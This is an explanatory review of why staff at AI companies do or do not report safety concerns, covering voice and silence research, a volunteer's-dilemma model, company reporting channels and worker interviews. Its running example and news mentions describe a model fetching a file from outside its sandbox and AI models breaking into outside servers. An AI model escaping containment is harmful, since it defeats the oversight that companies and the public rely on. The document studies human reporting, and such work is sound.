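# Why people inside AI companies do or do not report safety concerns, and what makes them more likely to speak up

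## How a safety concern travels inside an AI company

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the few other companies that build the most capable AI models test those models and run some of them internally before release. The engineers and researchers who do this work are often the first people, and sometimes the only ones, to learn that a model is misbehaving or that a colleague has skipped a safeguard. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in AI, argues in *Call on AI Companies* that many of the technology's risks are visible only from inside because it is complex and proprietary. Whether a danger gets attention can therefore depend on whether one employee reports it and how the person they tell responds.

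Speaking up means telling someone with the power to act about a problem, doubt or disagreement at work. Researchers who study organisations call it "voice". Morrison (2014), in *Employee Voice and Silence*, uses "upward voice" for suggestions, concerns and information that employees volunteer to someone higher up. Silence means consciously withholding a concern, which *Reading the Wind*, a study of how leaders' negative emotions affect their staff, distinguishes from having nothing to say. The two look the same from the outside, so a lack of reports doesn't show that a company's engineers have no concerns.

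Whistleblowing means reporting wrongdoing or danger to someone who can act on it, inside or outside the organisation. Near and Miceli's 1985 definition is perhaps the most common in academic work, according to *The Sound of Silence*, by the Office of the Public Sector Integrity Commissioner of Canada. It covers current and former members of an organisation, and practices that are illegal, immoral or illegitimate. By that definition, an email to the company's own compliance department can be whistleblowing, although people tend to use the word only for leaks. Research on employee voice mostly covers speaking up inside the company, and Morrison (2022), a sequel to the 2014 review, excludes external whistleblowing from its definition of voice. Findings about employees who disagree with their boss may therefore not hold for employees who contact a regulator.

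### The path of one concern

Suppose an engineer is testing an unreleased model in a sandbox, a sealed computing environment meant to keep it away from the internet and the company's other systems. In the logs, she sees that the model fetched a file from a server outside the sandbox. Nothing broke, the model finished its task and scored well, and the company plans to release it in nine days.

Her concern has to pass through six steps. She has to notice the problem, judge it serious and tell someone. That person has to hear it, somebody has to act, and somebody has to give her an answer. Other hazardous industries break the process down in a similar way. *Near-miss incident management in the chemical process industry* (2003) sets out a seven-stage framework for managing near misses (events that could have done harm but didn't), based on more than 100 interviews at 20 chemical and pharmaceutical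 sites. The framework is meant to let a site find the weak stage in its own programme.

**Noticing.** A test run can produce more log text than anyone will read, and nobody has a reason to open the logs when the score is good. If she had skipped them that afternoon, nobody would have raised the concern because nobody would have known about it.

**Judging it serious.** The fetched file could mean a wrong permission setting, a tool that a colleague left open on purpose, or a model getting around a barrier. *Characteristics of Organizational Climate and Perceived Wrongdoing Associated with Whistle-Blowing Decisions* (Miceli and Near, 1985) surveyed nearly 8,600 employees of 15 organisations and found that people who had observed apparent wrongdoing were more likely to report it if their evidence was convincing and the wrong was serious. She has only one line of evidence, and she can't tell how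 serious the matter is until she knows what that line means, so she may reasonably wait for a second instance. People whose job is to respond to alerts face the same difficulty. Weeks before OpenAI's models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, on-call staff investigated an alert and let the test continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

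**Telling someone.** If she believes the matter is serious and says nothing, that is silence in the strict sense. Its two main motives are fear of what will happen to her and futility, the belief that raising a concern will change nothing. *I feel I have no voice*, a study of hospital doctors in Ireland, calls silence from fear "quiescent" and silence from futility "acquiescent". Surveys can measure the two separately. In *Silence Among First-Line Managers in Eldercare and Their Continuous Improvement Work*, managers who had kept quiet rated statements such as "nothing would have changed anyway" to measure futility, and statements about bad past experiences of speaking up to measure fear. The difference matters in practice because an anonymous hotline may help a frightened engineer but does little for one who expects nobody to act on the message.

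Fear also depends on the team. *Breaking the silence* quotes the organisational scholar Amy Edmondson's definition of psychological safety as "a shared belief that the team is safe for interpersonal risk taking". On such a team, people expect that nobody will punish them for admitting an error, asking a question or disagreeing.

**Being heard.** Her manager may read the message between two meetings, reply with a thumbs-up and forget it. *I feel I have no voice* describes a "deaf effect" in organisations where people call for change and nobody listens or acts. Inquiries into failures of hospital care have repeatedly found staff in this position. According to *An integrative systematic review of employee silence and voice in healthcare*, they had often voiced their concerns, but managers did not act until a disaster. If concerns are lost at this step, getting more people to speak up helps less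 than it seems.

**Action.** Someone with authority has to stop the test, repair the sandbox, or decide that neither is necessary and say why. At this stage, people can treat the concern as smaller than it is. The team might close the one permission that let the model out without asking why the model looked for a way out, or the decision might fall to someone whose targets depend on the release date.

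If the company fixes everything but nobody tells the engineer, she will probably conclude that her message went nowhere, and next time she may not write one. The remedy researchers and companies have in mind is leadership acknowledgement, in which a leader visibly receives a concern, answers it and reports what happened as a result. *Perceived organizational silence climate and turnover intention* lists routine failure to respond among the management practices that studies most often link to silence, along with treating dissent as disloyalty in evaluations and promotions.

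### Who can receive it

An internal report is a concern that someone raises through any channel inside the organisation, from a conversation with a manager to a hotline entry. Escalation means passing a concern upward, or to a body that can stop or change the work.

The engineer's manager is the obvious first person to tell and knows the project, but also writes her performance review. An on-call responder, the person on shift to deal with alerts, may be able to halt a run within minutes but may not know about last month's alert. A safety team is better able to explain what the log line means, but such teams do not always last. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* reported one reorganisation in 2026, and after a change like that staff may no longer know whom to ask.

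OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) encourages staff to discuss safety concerns in the ordinary course of work first, because judging them takes a lot of context. Staff can also formally report a concern to the compliance department, either directly or through an Integrity Line that has taken anonymous reports since OpenAI introduced it in April 2024. Compliance can pass the concern to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group (an internal committee) or the board's Safety and Security Committee. These bodies make up the company's internal oversight of its safety decisions.

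Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, its framework for managing severe risks from its models, a Responsible Scaling Officer receives reports that the company has broken the policy. Staff can instead report to at least one executive who does not answer to that officer, and the board gets a quarterly update. A concern about the officer's conduct can go to a board member.

A third-party assessor is an outside organisation given access to a company's models, records or staff to judge its safety. For one review of Anthropic, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) also drew on this kind of access at Google, Meta and OpenAI. An assessor seems ideal for the engineer to approach, because it has technical knowledge and is outside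 her chain of command.

She may not be able to reach one freely, though. In November 2026 OpenAI admitted four assessors, among them Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers. If an employee approaches Apollo without prior approval, Apollo has to bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo establishes it independently. It may disclose that OpenAI declined to attest, according to the terms that the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Those terms let assessors question staff, but they make the programme a poor way for a worried employee to start a conversation.

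Employees can also take a concern outside the company, to a regulator or the press. OpenAI tells its staff that they may report to an outside authority, such as the California Attorney General, without notifying the company. Going to a newspaper is riskier, since even in the European Union the law protects public disclosure only in limited circumstances. Most people probably raise a concern internally first. The AI Whistleblower Initiative cites figures from the US financial regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, showing that three-quarters of the whistleblowers who won awards had first tried to resolve the matter within their organisation. These figures cover only people who eventually reported outside and won an award, so they do not show how many others tried internally and gave up.

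### Three kinds of speaking up

The engineer could write three different messages that Tuesday. She could escalate an anomaly by writing, "The model reached a server it should not have, can someone look?" She would be accusing nobody, and the main obstacles would be doubt about the evidence and lack of time. She could challenge a decision by writing, "We should not release this in nine days," which would mean contradicting someone with more power than she has. Or she could report misconduct by writing, "My manager saw this log and deleted it before the review," in which case somebody's job may depend on whether she is right.

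Different bodies of research cover each kind of concern, and a result about one kind is weak evidence about another. Incident records and near-miss programmes deal mainly with anomalies, while studies of voice and leadership deal mainly with suggestions and disagreement. Whistleblowing research and most of the relevant law deal with misconduct. *Confronting Co-workers*, a study of military personnel, separates reporting misconduct to an authority, which organisations support with formal complaint systems, from constructive suggestions among peers, which depend on trust.

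OpenAI handles reports of misconduct differently from AI safety concerns. It investigates reports of misconduct, aims to acknowledge them within two business days and normally gives an update within 30. For an AI safety concern, it promises to say when its review has ended but sets no deadline. The review is meant to check that the right people are making the decision with enough information, and OpenAI does not regard it as a formal investigation. OpenAI counts intentional violations of its AI safety policies as misconduct, but lists failure to comply with its Preparedness Framework (its rules for severe risks) as an example of a safety concern. Which procedure an engineer's report follows may therefore depend on whether she can show that someone acted intentionally.

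### What is particular to AI work

Many of the dangers involve no illegal conduct. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) points out that a company may create a serious risk without breaking the law if it releases a model without following its own safety protocol. It also notes that many existing whistleblower protections centre on violations of the law. An engineer with a sound technical concern may therefore have no recognised offence to report.

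Schedules are short. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists assessments of two OpenAI models, with entries dated 18 November and 11 December 2025, about three weeks apart. Understanding an ambiguous log line can easily take longer than that, and anyone who wants to wait has to argue for postponing a scheduled date.

Much of the pay is equity, meaning shares or rights to shares, which employees earn in instalments ("vesting"), commonly over four years. Someone who leaves early, willingly or not, normally loses whatever has not vested. An engineer with a $2 million grant that vests evenly over four years forfeits $1.25 million of it if she loses her job after eighteen months, and more if the company's value has risen. Equity also ties her wealth to the company's success. In a 2024 open letter quoted in Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), more than a dozen current and former employees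 of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". Employees who hold equity share those incentives.

Most US employees also work "at will", which means the employer can dismiss them for any reason or none, unless a statute or contract rules that reason out. Statutes and contracts often rule out retaliation, which is harming a person because they raised a concern, so disputes tend to be about the employer's motive. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) describes one such disagreement, over dismissals in October 2026. One of the researchers said OpenAI had told him he was fired over how he communicated with METR, while the company denied that the firings were about speaking out. Retaliation can also be less obvious than dismissal, such as exclusion from meetings or a poor review.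 OpenAI's definition includes isolating someone but excludes "honest feedback or performance management", so an employee who gets a poor review after raising a concern may struggle to prove it was retaliation.

Some employees have also signed a non-disparagement agreement, a contract not to criticise the company. Anthropic has pledged that none of its own agreements of this kind will prevent anyone from raising safety concerns.

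Finally, the field is small. thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* includes a post by Jasmine Wang, one of the three, who guessed that the 1,386 people who had signed a petition on slowing AI development were 8 to 10 percent of all staff at the leading AI companies. That would put the total at roughly 14,000 to 17,000. Even if the guess is well off, an engineer who raises a concern and later leaves one of these companies will probably meet former colleagues at the next, and they will remember whether she was right and how she raised it.

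### The kinds of evidence

No single method covers all six steps. Theories of voice and silence suggest why a concern stops at a particular step, but they still need testing. Interviews and surveys of AI workers provide the most direct evidence, but they only include people who are willing to talk. Documented cases show the order of events and who knew what at each point, but the public mostly hears of cases that ended badly, because a concern that a manager resolves quickly rarely leaves a public record.

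Controlled experiments can test cause and effect, such as whether a leader's reply to one person changes what the next person does, but they usually take place in artificial settings where nobody's shares or career are at risk. Field studies follow real teams with real managers, but a team that speaks freely under an open leader may also differ from other teams in other ways. Aviation, nuclear power and spaceflight have decades of reports and accident investigations, but people in those industries agree far more on what counts as a failure than people in AI do.

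Company policies and laws show what an employee has been promised, but it is harder to find out what happens in practice. When the AI Whistleblower Initiative surveyed the major AI companies in 2025, none published figures on how many reports they had received or what came of them.

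## Theories of why people speak up or stay silent

In the simplest theory of speaking up, an engineer who finds something odd in a model's logs decides whether to report it by estimating what a report would achieve and what she would lose by making it. This theory is precise enough to express in numbers. Other theories start from how many colleagues know about the problem, how managers react to bad news, or what people learned in earlier jobs, and they lead to different advice about what a company should change.

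### The individual calculation

Let p be the chance that someone with authority heeds the report, and V the value to her of the change that follows. Let r be the chance of retaliation, R what retaliation would cost her, and e the effort of writing the report and defending it. She reports when

p × V > r × R + e

*Organizational Dissidence*, Near and Miceli's 1985 model of whistleblowing, takes much the same approach. It draws on expectancy theory, in which a person's motivation to act depends on how likely each outcome is and how much the person wants or dreads it.

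Suppose, using invented numbers, that the engineer has $1.25 million of unvested equity. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of the most capable AI models, says AI staff fear losing such equity. The engineer thinks reporting carries a 20 percent chance of losing it all, an expected loss of $250,000, and she values the effort at another $10,000. A proper investigation before release would be worth $2 million to her, but she thinks a report has only a 10 percent chance of leading to one. Reporting is therefore worth $200,000 to her and costs $260,000, so she stays silent.

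Either of two changes would lead her to report. Halving the retaliation risk cuts the cost of reporting to $135,000, which is $65,000 less than the report's value. Doubling the chance of being heeded instead raises the report's value to $400,000, which is $140,000 more than the original cost.

That comparison overstates the benefit of the second change. At the original odds, she would report only if she valued the investigation at more than $2.6 million. Halving the retaliation risk lowers that threshold to $1.35 million, and doubling the chance of being heeded lowers it to $1.3 million, so the two changes would persuade almost the same people. They differ more at the extremes. If she is certain that nobody will act, the left-hand side is zero, and even perfect protection from retaliation gives her no reason to make the effort.

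Evidence is mixed on whether fear of retaliation or doubt that reporting will work matters more to people. In a 1981 survey of US federal employees that Near and Miceli cite, about 80 percent named effectiveness as one of the two most important factors in deciding whether to report, and about 40 percent named protection from retaliation. SIOP's *The Bridge Connecting Science and Practice*, a review from a professional society of workplace psychologists, cites some evidence that apathy is more common than fear. But when Frances Milliken of New York University and two colleagues interviewed 40 employees, the belief that speaking up would make no difference was the third most common reason for silence, according to NYU Stern's *Research in the News*.

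In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) studied 30 well-known whistleblowing cases from 1978 to 2020. At least 13 of the whistleblowers had feared retaliation, and at least 12 had doubted that anyone would act. All 30 eventually reported, so the cases can't show which worry keeps people silent.

Beri and Baker also judged that at least 26 of the 30 had acted partly for moral reasons. The formula can account for this with an extra term on the left that isn't multiplied by p, because the engineer may value having done the right thing even if nobody listens. But a large enough moral term can explain any report, which makes the theory hard to refute unless someone measures that term separately.

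The formula also treats p and r as separate and fixed, but a manager who fixes the problem and thanks her changes both. Managers may respond to her incentives, too. McCombs School of Business' *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire* describes a theoretical model in which very large rewards for reporting to a regulator lead managers to withhold information about defects from their staff, who then have less to report and less chance to fix anything.

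### When several people know

If ten people on the engineer's team have seen the same log, one report would be enough, and each of them would rather someone else made it. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) models this situation as a game and links it to "diffusion of responsibility", the tendency of bystanders to leave action to one another.

There are N witnesses. If at least one reports, everyone gains b, and each person who reports loses c, which is smaller than b. If nobody reports, everyone gets zero. A sole witness would therefore always report. With two or more witnesses, each one's best choice depends on what the others do.

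Kwak, Lees and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Helping Behavior in Emergency Evacuations using Volunteer's Dilemma Game*, set out the solution in which everyone behaves alike. Call q the probability that any one witness stays silent. Reporting gives her b − c for certain. Staying silent gives her b unless all the other N − 1 witnesses are silent too, so on average it gives her b × (1 − q^(N−1)). In equilibrium the two must be equal, because otherwise everyone would switch to the better option. Setting them equal gives q^(N−1) = c/b, and therefore:

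- each witness stays silent with probability (c/b)^(1/(N−1))
- nobody reports with probability (c/b)^(N/(N−1))

If reporting costs a fifth of the benefit, so that c/b = 0.2, the results are as follows.

| Witnesses | Each stays silent | Nobody reports |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 4% |
| 5 | 67% | 13% |
| 10 | 84% | 17% |
| 100 | 98% | 20% |

The average number of reports stays between 1.6 and 1.7 in every row, but the chance that nobody reports rises with the number of witnesses. This is rare with two witnesses who each report 80 percent of the time, but happens in one case out of five with a hundred who each report less than 2 percent of the time. Making reporting less of a burden lowers that chance at any group size. For ten witnesses, halving c/b to 0.1 cuts it from 17 to 8 percent.

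These results rest on strong assumptions. They assume that one report always works, that everyone has as much to gain and lose as everyone else, and that everyone knows how many others have seen the problem. They also assume that people decide at the same moment, without talking to each other, and care only about their own payoffs.

Several of these assumptions fail in an office. For example, a manager may ignore the first complaint and act on the third. *Shared rewarding overcomes defection traps in generalized volunteer's dilemmas* (2013) models this case by requiring a minimum number of volunteers, each of whom loses something even if the effort fails. Once that minimum is two or more, universal silence becomes stable even without a hostile manager, because a lone reporter would suffer that loss and achieve nothing.

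Colleagues can also watch each other and wait for someone else to speak up first. Weesie (1994), in *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma*, analyses this version, in which each person chooses how long to wait. With nine days until a release, the delay itself could do the damage. Colleagues can also speak up together. Weesie and Franzen (1998), in *Cost Sharing in a Volunteer's Dilemma*, found that people are more willing to volunteer when they share the burden, although their willingness still falls as the group grows.

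The result is stranger when people would lose different amounts by reporting. Suppose a senior researcher would lose 10 percent of the benefit and a new hire 40 percent. In equilibrium, each must be indifferent between reporting and staying silent. This holds for the new hire only if the senior researcher stays silent 40 percent of the time, and for the senior researcher only if the new hire stays silent 10 percent of the time. The person with more to lose therefore reports more often, the reverse of what most people would expect. Diekmann (1993), in *Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game*, reported experimental data that contradicted the equilibrium prediction for unequal players.

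The basic game's predictions have also had mixed success in the laboratory. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, found that individuals volunteered less in larger groups, as predicted, but that larger groups were less likely to end up with no volunteer, contrary to the prediction. One likely reason is that people differ. Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, estimated that 15 to 36 percent of their subjects actively preferred to be the one who helped. Even at 15 percent, ten randomly chosen witnesses would include at least one such person about 80 percent of the time. But helping cost those subjects only $1 or $4, and the share fell at the higher price, so it may be far smaller when someone's equity is at risk.

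The individual half of the theory is therefore better supported than the collective half. Either way, the practical remedy is to give one named person the job of reporting. If everyone knows that the on-call responder must escalate a sandbox breach, the responder can't count on anyone else to do it, and the others don't have to guess whether someone will.

### Leaving instead

Both calculations leave out a third option, resigning. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that people who see an organisation getting worse can leave (exit) or try to change it from within (voice). In his account, loyalty discourages exit, which gives voice more time to work. If leaving is easy, the people who care most about quality may go first, and the organisation loses its best critics.

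A researcher at an AI company who has offers from rival laboratories can leave instead of arguing. But Near and Miceli expect people with good alternatives to blow the whistle more often, because they depend less on their employer and have less to fear from it. Unvested equity has the opposite effects, because it makes both leaving and retaliation more expensive for the employee. Whether outside offers do more to encourage leaving or speaking up is an empirical question, and the answer may well differ between a disagreement over a release date and an accusation against a manager.

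Greater loyalty to an employer doesn't always seem to make people more likely to speak up. *Organizational Commitment and Whistle-Blowing* studied a national sample of US management accountants and found that those with moderate commitment to their employer were the most likely to say they would report wrongdoing, though intentions are weaker evidence than actions. Case studies that Near and Miceli cite suggest that loyalty also changes as people try to report. Most of the corporate whistleblowers in these cases thought of themselves as very loyal, tried internal channels first, and went outside only after managers had rebuffed and punished them.

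### Four decisions

Near and Miceli's model breaks whistleblowing into four decisions. The observer decides whether the activity is wrong, and then whether to report it. Managers decide whether to stop the activity, and then whether to punish the person who reported it. The cycle can repeat, for instance when managers ignore someone's report and that person goes to a regulator. Reports moved outside the organisation in Beri and Baker's cases, where half of the first reports went to an outsider and at least 83 percent of the last ones did.

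Like most research on whistleblowing, the model suits misconduct better than technical doubts. The first decision is whether something wrong has happened, and an employee who sees an ambiguous log line may never get past it, because nobody can yet say. A team may also be so used to small breaches that they no longer look wrong, a process known as normalisation of deviance.

Near and Miceli suggest that at the second decision, people first consider whether a report would work. They consider the risk of retaliation only if they think the report might succeed. Two earlier studies by Near and colleagues support this order. Whistleblowers' willingness to complain again was closely related to whether they thought managers' attitudes had changed, and not to whether they had suffered retaliation. But people who had already reported once may be unusually hard to frighten, so the finding may not hold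 for someone deciding for the first time.

The fourth decision depends on power. Managers have less freedom to punish a person they can't easily replace, so a leading researcher ought to be better protected than a junior tester or a contractor. Near and Miceli admit that the one early test of this idea used crude measures and gave mixed results.

### How silence spreads through a company

*Organizational silence* (Morrison and Milliken, 2000) explains where the engineer's estimates of p and r come from and why a whole workforce can come to share the same pessimistic estimates.

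In their account, silence starts with senior managers, who dislike criticism, especially from below. Some hold unstated beliefs that make criticism easy to dismiss: that employees are self-interested, that management knows best, and that agreement is a sign of a healthy organisation. These managers centralise decisions, set up few channels for feedback and react to bad news with irritation. Employees then discuss their experiences and conclude together that speaking up is dangerous or pointless.

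Those conclusions can be wrong. *Sounds of Silence*, Morrison and Milliken's shorter version of the argument, gives the example of someone who voices dissent and soon afterwards misses an expected promotion. Colleagues connect the two events, the story spreads, and before long many people believe that the company punishes dissent, whatever the real reason was. The same could happen after OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026. Even if the company's account is accurate, colleagues who can't check it will draw their own conclusions.

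The theory implies that people may overestimate both the danger and the futility of speaking up, and that a policy document won't change their minds. Morrison and Milliken recommend that leaders regularly seek out criticism, reward people who bring risky information and provide anonymous channels. Where silence is already entrenched, they suggest bringing in new top managers. They offer little direct evidence for the whole chain from managers' beliefs to employees' silence. In their interviews with working MBA students, 85 percent had felt unable to raise some concern at work. This shows that silence is common, but not that managers' fear of criticism causes it.

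### Rules people bring with them

An engineer may also keep quiet in her first week, before she has heard any stories about her new employer. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, attribute this kind of silence to beliefs about speaking up that people take for granted. From interviews in a large corporation and later surveys, they identified five:

- The boss identifies with the current way of doing things and will take criticism of it personally.
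- You need solid data or a solution before you speak.
- Don't go over your boss's head.
- Don't embarrass your boss in front of others.
- Speaking up will hurt your career.

Glassenberg (2012), in *Exploring Implicit Voice Theories at Work*, describes implicit voice theories as beliefs that people learn from dealing with authority over time, which is why they can carry them from job to job. Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* reports from the study that speaking up may simply seem out of place, so these beliefs need not feel like fear.

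The second and third rules are a particular problem for reporting AI safety concerns, because solid data may not be available before a release and most formal channels bypass the employee's manager. *'Be a Model, Not a Critic'* interprets Detert and Edmondson's work as showing that employees typically rely on these beliefs, rather than on formal systems, when deciding whether to speak.

Detert and Edmondson found that the five beliefs helped explain silence beyond other known factors. Starbuck later tested the beliefs in *Managing Insidious Barriers to Upward Communication in Organizations* (2016) and found that they predicted employees' own reports of speaking up much better than their supervisors' reports of it. Supervisors may overlook or forget what their staff tell them. But part of the original link may also exist only because the same people answered the questions about beliefs and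 about silence.

### Where the theories disagree

The table lists what each theory implies for the three things a company or legislature can most easily change, and a finding that would count against that theory.

| Theory | Leaders' responses | Appraisal | Legal protection | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual calculation | Acting on one report encourages the next | Poor reviews for dissent deter it and credit encourages it | Helps, unless people expect nobody to act | People who expect success at little cost stay as silent as everyone else |
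| Volunteer's dilemma | Naming a responsible person works better than a general appeal | Credit for reporting makes people less inclined to wait for others | Lowers the cost, so fewer problems go unreported | Individuals are no quieter when more colleagues know |
| Exit and voice | Ignoring concerns leads to resignations | Poor reviews push critics out and quieter staff remain | Makes speaking up more attractive compared with leaving | People whose concerns leaders ignored leave no more often than others |
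| Four decisions | Fixing the problem encourages future reports more than sparing the reporter does | Staff who are easy to replace suffer most | Matters only to people who think a report could work | Protection has the same effect on people who expect to fail |
| Organisational silence | Staff generalise from a single reaction | One unexplained missed promotion can silence onlookers | Does little unless leaders also change | Staff judge the risks accurately |
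| Unspoken rules | An invitation to speak does little until experience contradicts the rule | New criteria change behaviour slowly | Does little, because people rarely consult the law | People drop the rules soon after joining a more open company |

One way to tell the two explanations apart is to look at how quickly behavior changes. If the engineer is calculating, she should become more willing to report as soon as she learns that the odds have improved, whereas if she is following rules from earlier jobs, the change could take years. A company that strengthens its protections and sees no increase in reports after six months can't tell which explanation is true, because its staff may not believe the new promises. It would also have to ask them what they think would happen if they spoke up.

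## What AI workers say in interviews and surveys

Academic researchers have asked technology staff what happens when they speak up, although rarely at the companies that build the most capable models. In *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed people who worked on "responsible AI", the industry's name for efforts to make AI systems fair and accountable. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues spoke mainly to staff whose job was to bring ethics into product development. In *It's about power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues asked software engineers about any ethical concern they had had with a system they worked on.

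| Study | Who took part | How the researchers found them | Fieldwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rakova and colleagues | 26 people at 19 organisations, 21 of them in the US | Personal contacts and referrals | Late 2019 |
| Widder and colleagues | 115 survey respondents, 21 of whom also gave interviews | Open invitations on Twitter, message boards and a programming site's blog, and at a meetup | May to August 2022 |
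| Ali and colleagues | 25 people, four of whom did not specialise in responsible AI | Messages to more than 150 people, plus referrals | 2022 |

The concerns were mostly about biased algorithms, privacy, and military or surveillance uses of software. An engineer whose model has left its sandbox has a different problem, but she works under similar managers and release dates.

None of these samples can show how common an experience is. Widder and colleagues sought people who already had a concern, and they warn against generalizing about prevalence. Many of the people Ali and colleagues approached declined, some because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers, and four participants refused to be recorded. The most frightened staff are probably missing, but people with a grievance may have been more willing to talk, so it's hard to say which way the samples are biased.

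### Getting a hearing before launch

Few of the ethics staff Ali and colleagues interviewed described open hostility. One said nobody had opposed her suggestions, but teams were under pressure to launch and felt they had no time. Product managers controlled the time and money, and they often brought in the ethics staff after training a model and shortly before deploying it, when any serious change would delay the launch. A former engineer said that sometimes no vice-president would back the ethics team if that meant delaying someone else's product.

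The researchers also interviewed a director who worked outside ethics. He had never consulted his company's fairness team, and said fairness problems rarely came up because the company was well managed. Yet academics had publicly criticised its algorithms for racial bias several times. The director may have been defending his employer to a stranger, or he may have believed what he said, since few people report problems to a manager who is sure there are none.

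Workers who raised a problem had to meet a high standard of proof. An intern at a company that made money from user engagement had to look for evidence that leaving a harmful feature alone would cost more than restricting it. He never saw such evidence during his internship. The feature's supporters did not have to prove that it was harmless, so uncertainty favoured the launch.

Some staff got around this by describing their concerns differently. One interviewee rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" and told teams that she was there to help them make a better product. This approach works when making the product safer also makes it better, but it is much less useful to someone who thinks the company should not release the product at all.

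Eleven of the 26 people Rakova and colleagues interviewed did their responsible AI work as volunteers, outside their official jobs, and one interviewee said many volunteers had trouble fitting this work into their performance evaluations. Some had put their careers at risk to investigate possible bias in models close to deployment. In several cases, their findings persuaded the company to set up a full-time team.

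Whether a manager listened often depended on who was speaking. Several interviewees said their concerns got attention because they were senior. A data scientist who volunteered with a responsible AI team had seen ethical problems but struggled to get managers and the team to discuss them. Frequent reorganisations can also break up the relationships that informal influence depends on; an intern in Ali and colleagues' study had three bosses in three months.

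A few companies relied less on individual persuasion. In Ali and colleagues' study, a small minority of participants described mandatory impact assessments at the start of a project, with a committee reviewing sensitive uses. Most of these participants liked the arrangement. At a workshop Rakova and colleagues ran at a machine learning conference, several groups called for a veto that employees, internal committees and board members could all use. These are practitioners' opinions about what would help, and neither study compared outcomes at companies with and without such arrangements.

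### What happened to engineers' objections

One engineer in Widder and colleagues' study raised concerns on two projects, with very different results. When he noticed a possible safety problem in simulations of construction cranes, the company investigated thoroughly and found a data entry error. High-profile crane accidents had already made everyone nervous. On the other project, a client wanted software that rounded off the coordinates of properties, which could have wrongly denied people flood insurance. He suggested flagging borderline cases for further checking. The client told him she didn't care, his manager threatened to fire him, and he quit.

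The same person succeeded once and failed once, so his courage and way of speaking are unlikely to explain the whole difference. Widder and colleagues found that concerns were harder to resolve the more they challenged the organisation's goals. Fixing a bug usually serves the company's purpose, while dropping a feature may lose it a client. An employee of a payday lender objected to the whole business model but saw no point in saying so, because he would have been asking the founders to shut the company down.

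An AI company might therefore respond well to reports of sandbox faults and badly to an engineer who questions the release date.

Some engineers had enough leverage to change management's decisions. One, who worked on hospital software, refused to roll out a rushed update that might endanger patients. He told his manager to write him up or fire him, and management reconsidered. Another respondent turned down a contract on ethical grounds, but the company hired someone else. He thought afterwards that he might have done more good by taking the job and doing it badly.

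Other respondents acted on their objections without voicing them. One deliberately built a poor tool for getting past spam filters, and another only pretended to finish a task. This looks like weak performance to a manager, so the company never learns that anyone objected.

Money was the most obvious restraint. Respondents mentioned families, debts and the need to keep a job, while those with savings or no dependants found it easier to act. One interviewee said that Indian engineers on H-1B visas, which tie the right to stay in the US to a job, have to find new work quickly or leave if they lose it. Another had worked in the aid sector, which is a small field like AI safety. When they raised an ethical concern there, a director pointed out the sector's size and said their career in it was more or less over.

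A friendly workplace sometimes made it harder to raise concerns. Some survey respondents found it difficult to object because their boss was pleasant or the owners had tried to bond with them. One interviewee said that working remotely helped him escalate a concern because he felt less attached to his manager and cared less what the manager thought.

A larger survey suggests that many developers would go along with a questionable instruction. The research firm RIWI surveyed 421 developers in 2024, according to IT Brew's *what to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026). More than half regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, and 74 percent said they would build a tool that restricted certain human freedoms, such as one for surveilling citizens. The second answer is more believable because people usually try to look good in surveys. But the project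 was hypothetical, and developers who agree to build something might still object first.

### Staff at the frontier companies

Evidence from the leading AI companies is thinner. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* (Perrigo, 2024) describes a report that the US State Department commissioned from a company called Gladstone AI. Gladstone spoke to more than 200 experts, some of them employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. The report did not name the people it quoted.

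One person said their lab took a lax approach to safety because it didn't want to slow down. Another thought their lab could not contain the kind of system it expected to build soon. An expert with direct knowledge of one lab's practices judged that it was gaming its safety evaluations, the tests meant to reveal whether a model is dangerous.

Jeremie Harris, Gladstone's chief executive, said many of these people had considered going public and expected to lose influence over later decisions if they did. This motive differs from fear of punishment, and also from a sense of futility, because someone who believes that nobody listens has no influence to protect. An employee who has influence may save it for a more serious problem, and can make the same choice again when that problem arrives. The people who avoided publicity may still have spoken up internally, since telling a manager risks less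 influence than telling a newspaper.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative has also interviewed current and former staff of frontier companies. One insider expected subtle, indirect consequences for using official channels and thought open retaliation, such as dismissal, was less likely. Others suspected that a report would achieve nothing. The initiative used these interviews in a campaign for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, so it had a reason to choose quotations that showed distrust. But it also said that its conversations gave it a reasonably good impression of at least one company.

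The subtle consequences might include being passed over for praise and promotions. In testimonies that the website frominside.ai published in September 2026, AI workers described companies that celebrate the people who build models more than the people who urge caution. This can affect behaviour even if no manager retaliates, because an ambitious engineer can see which colleagues get ahead. But the testimonies may not be representative, because people choose to contribute them, and someone whose manager thanked her for stopping a test has less reason to write one.

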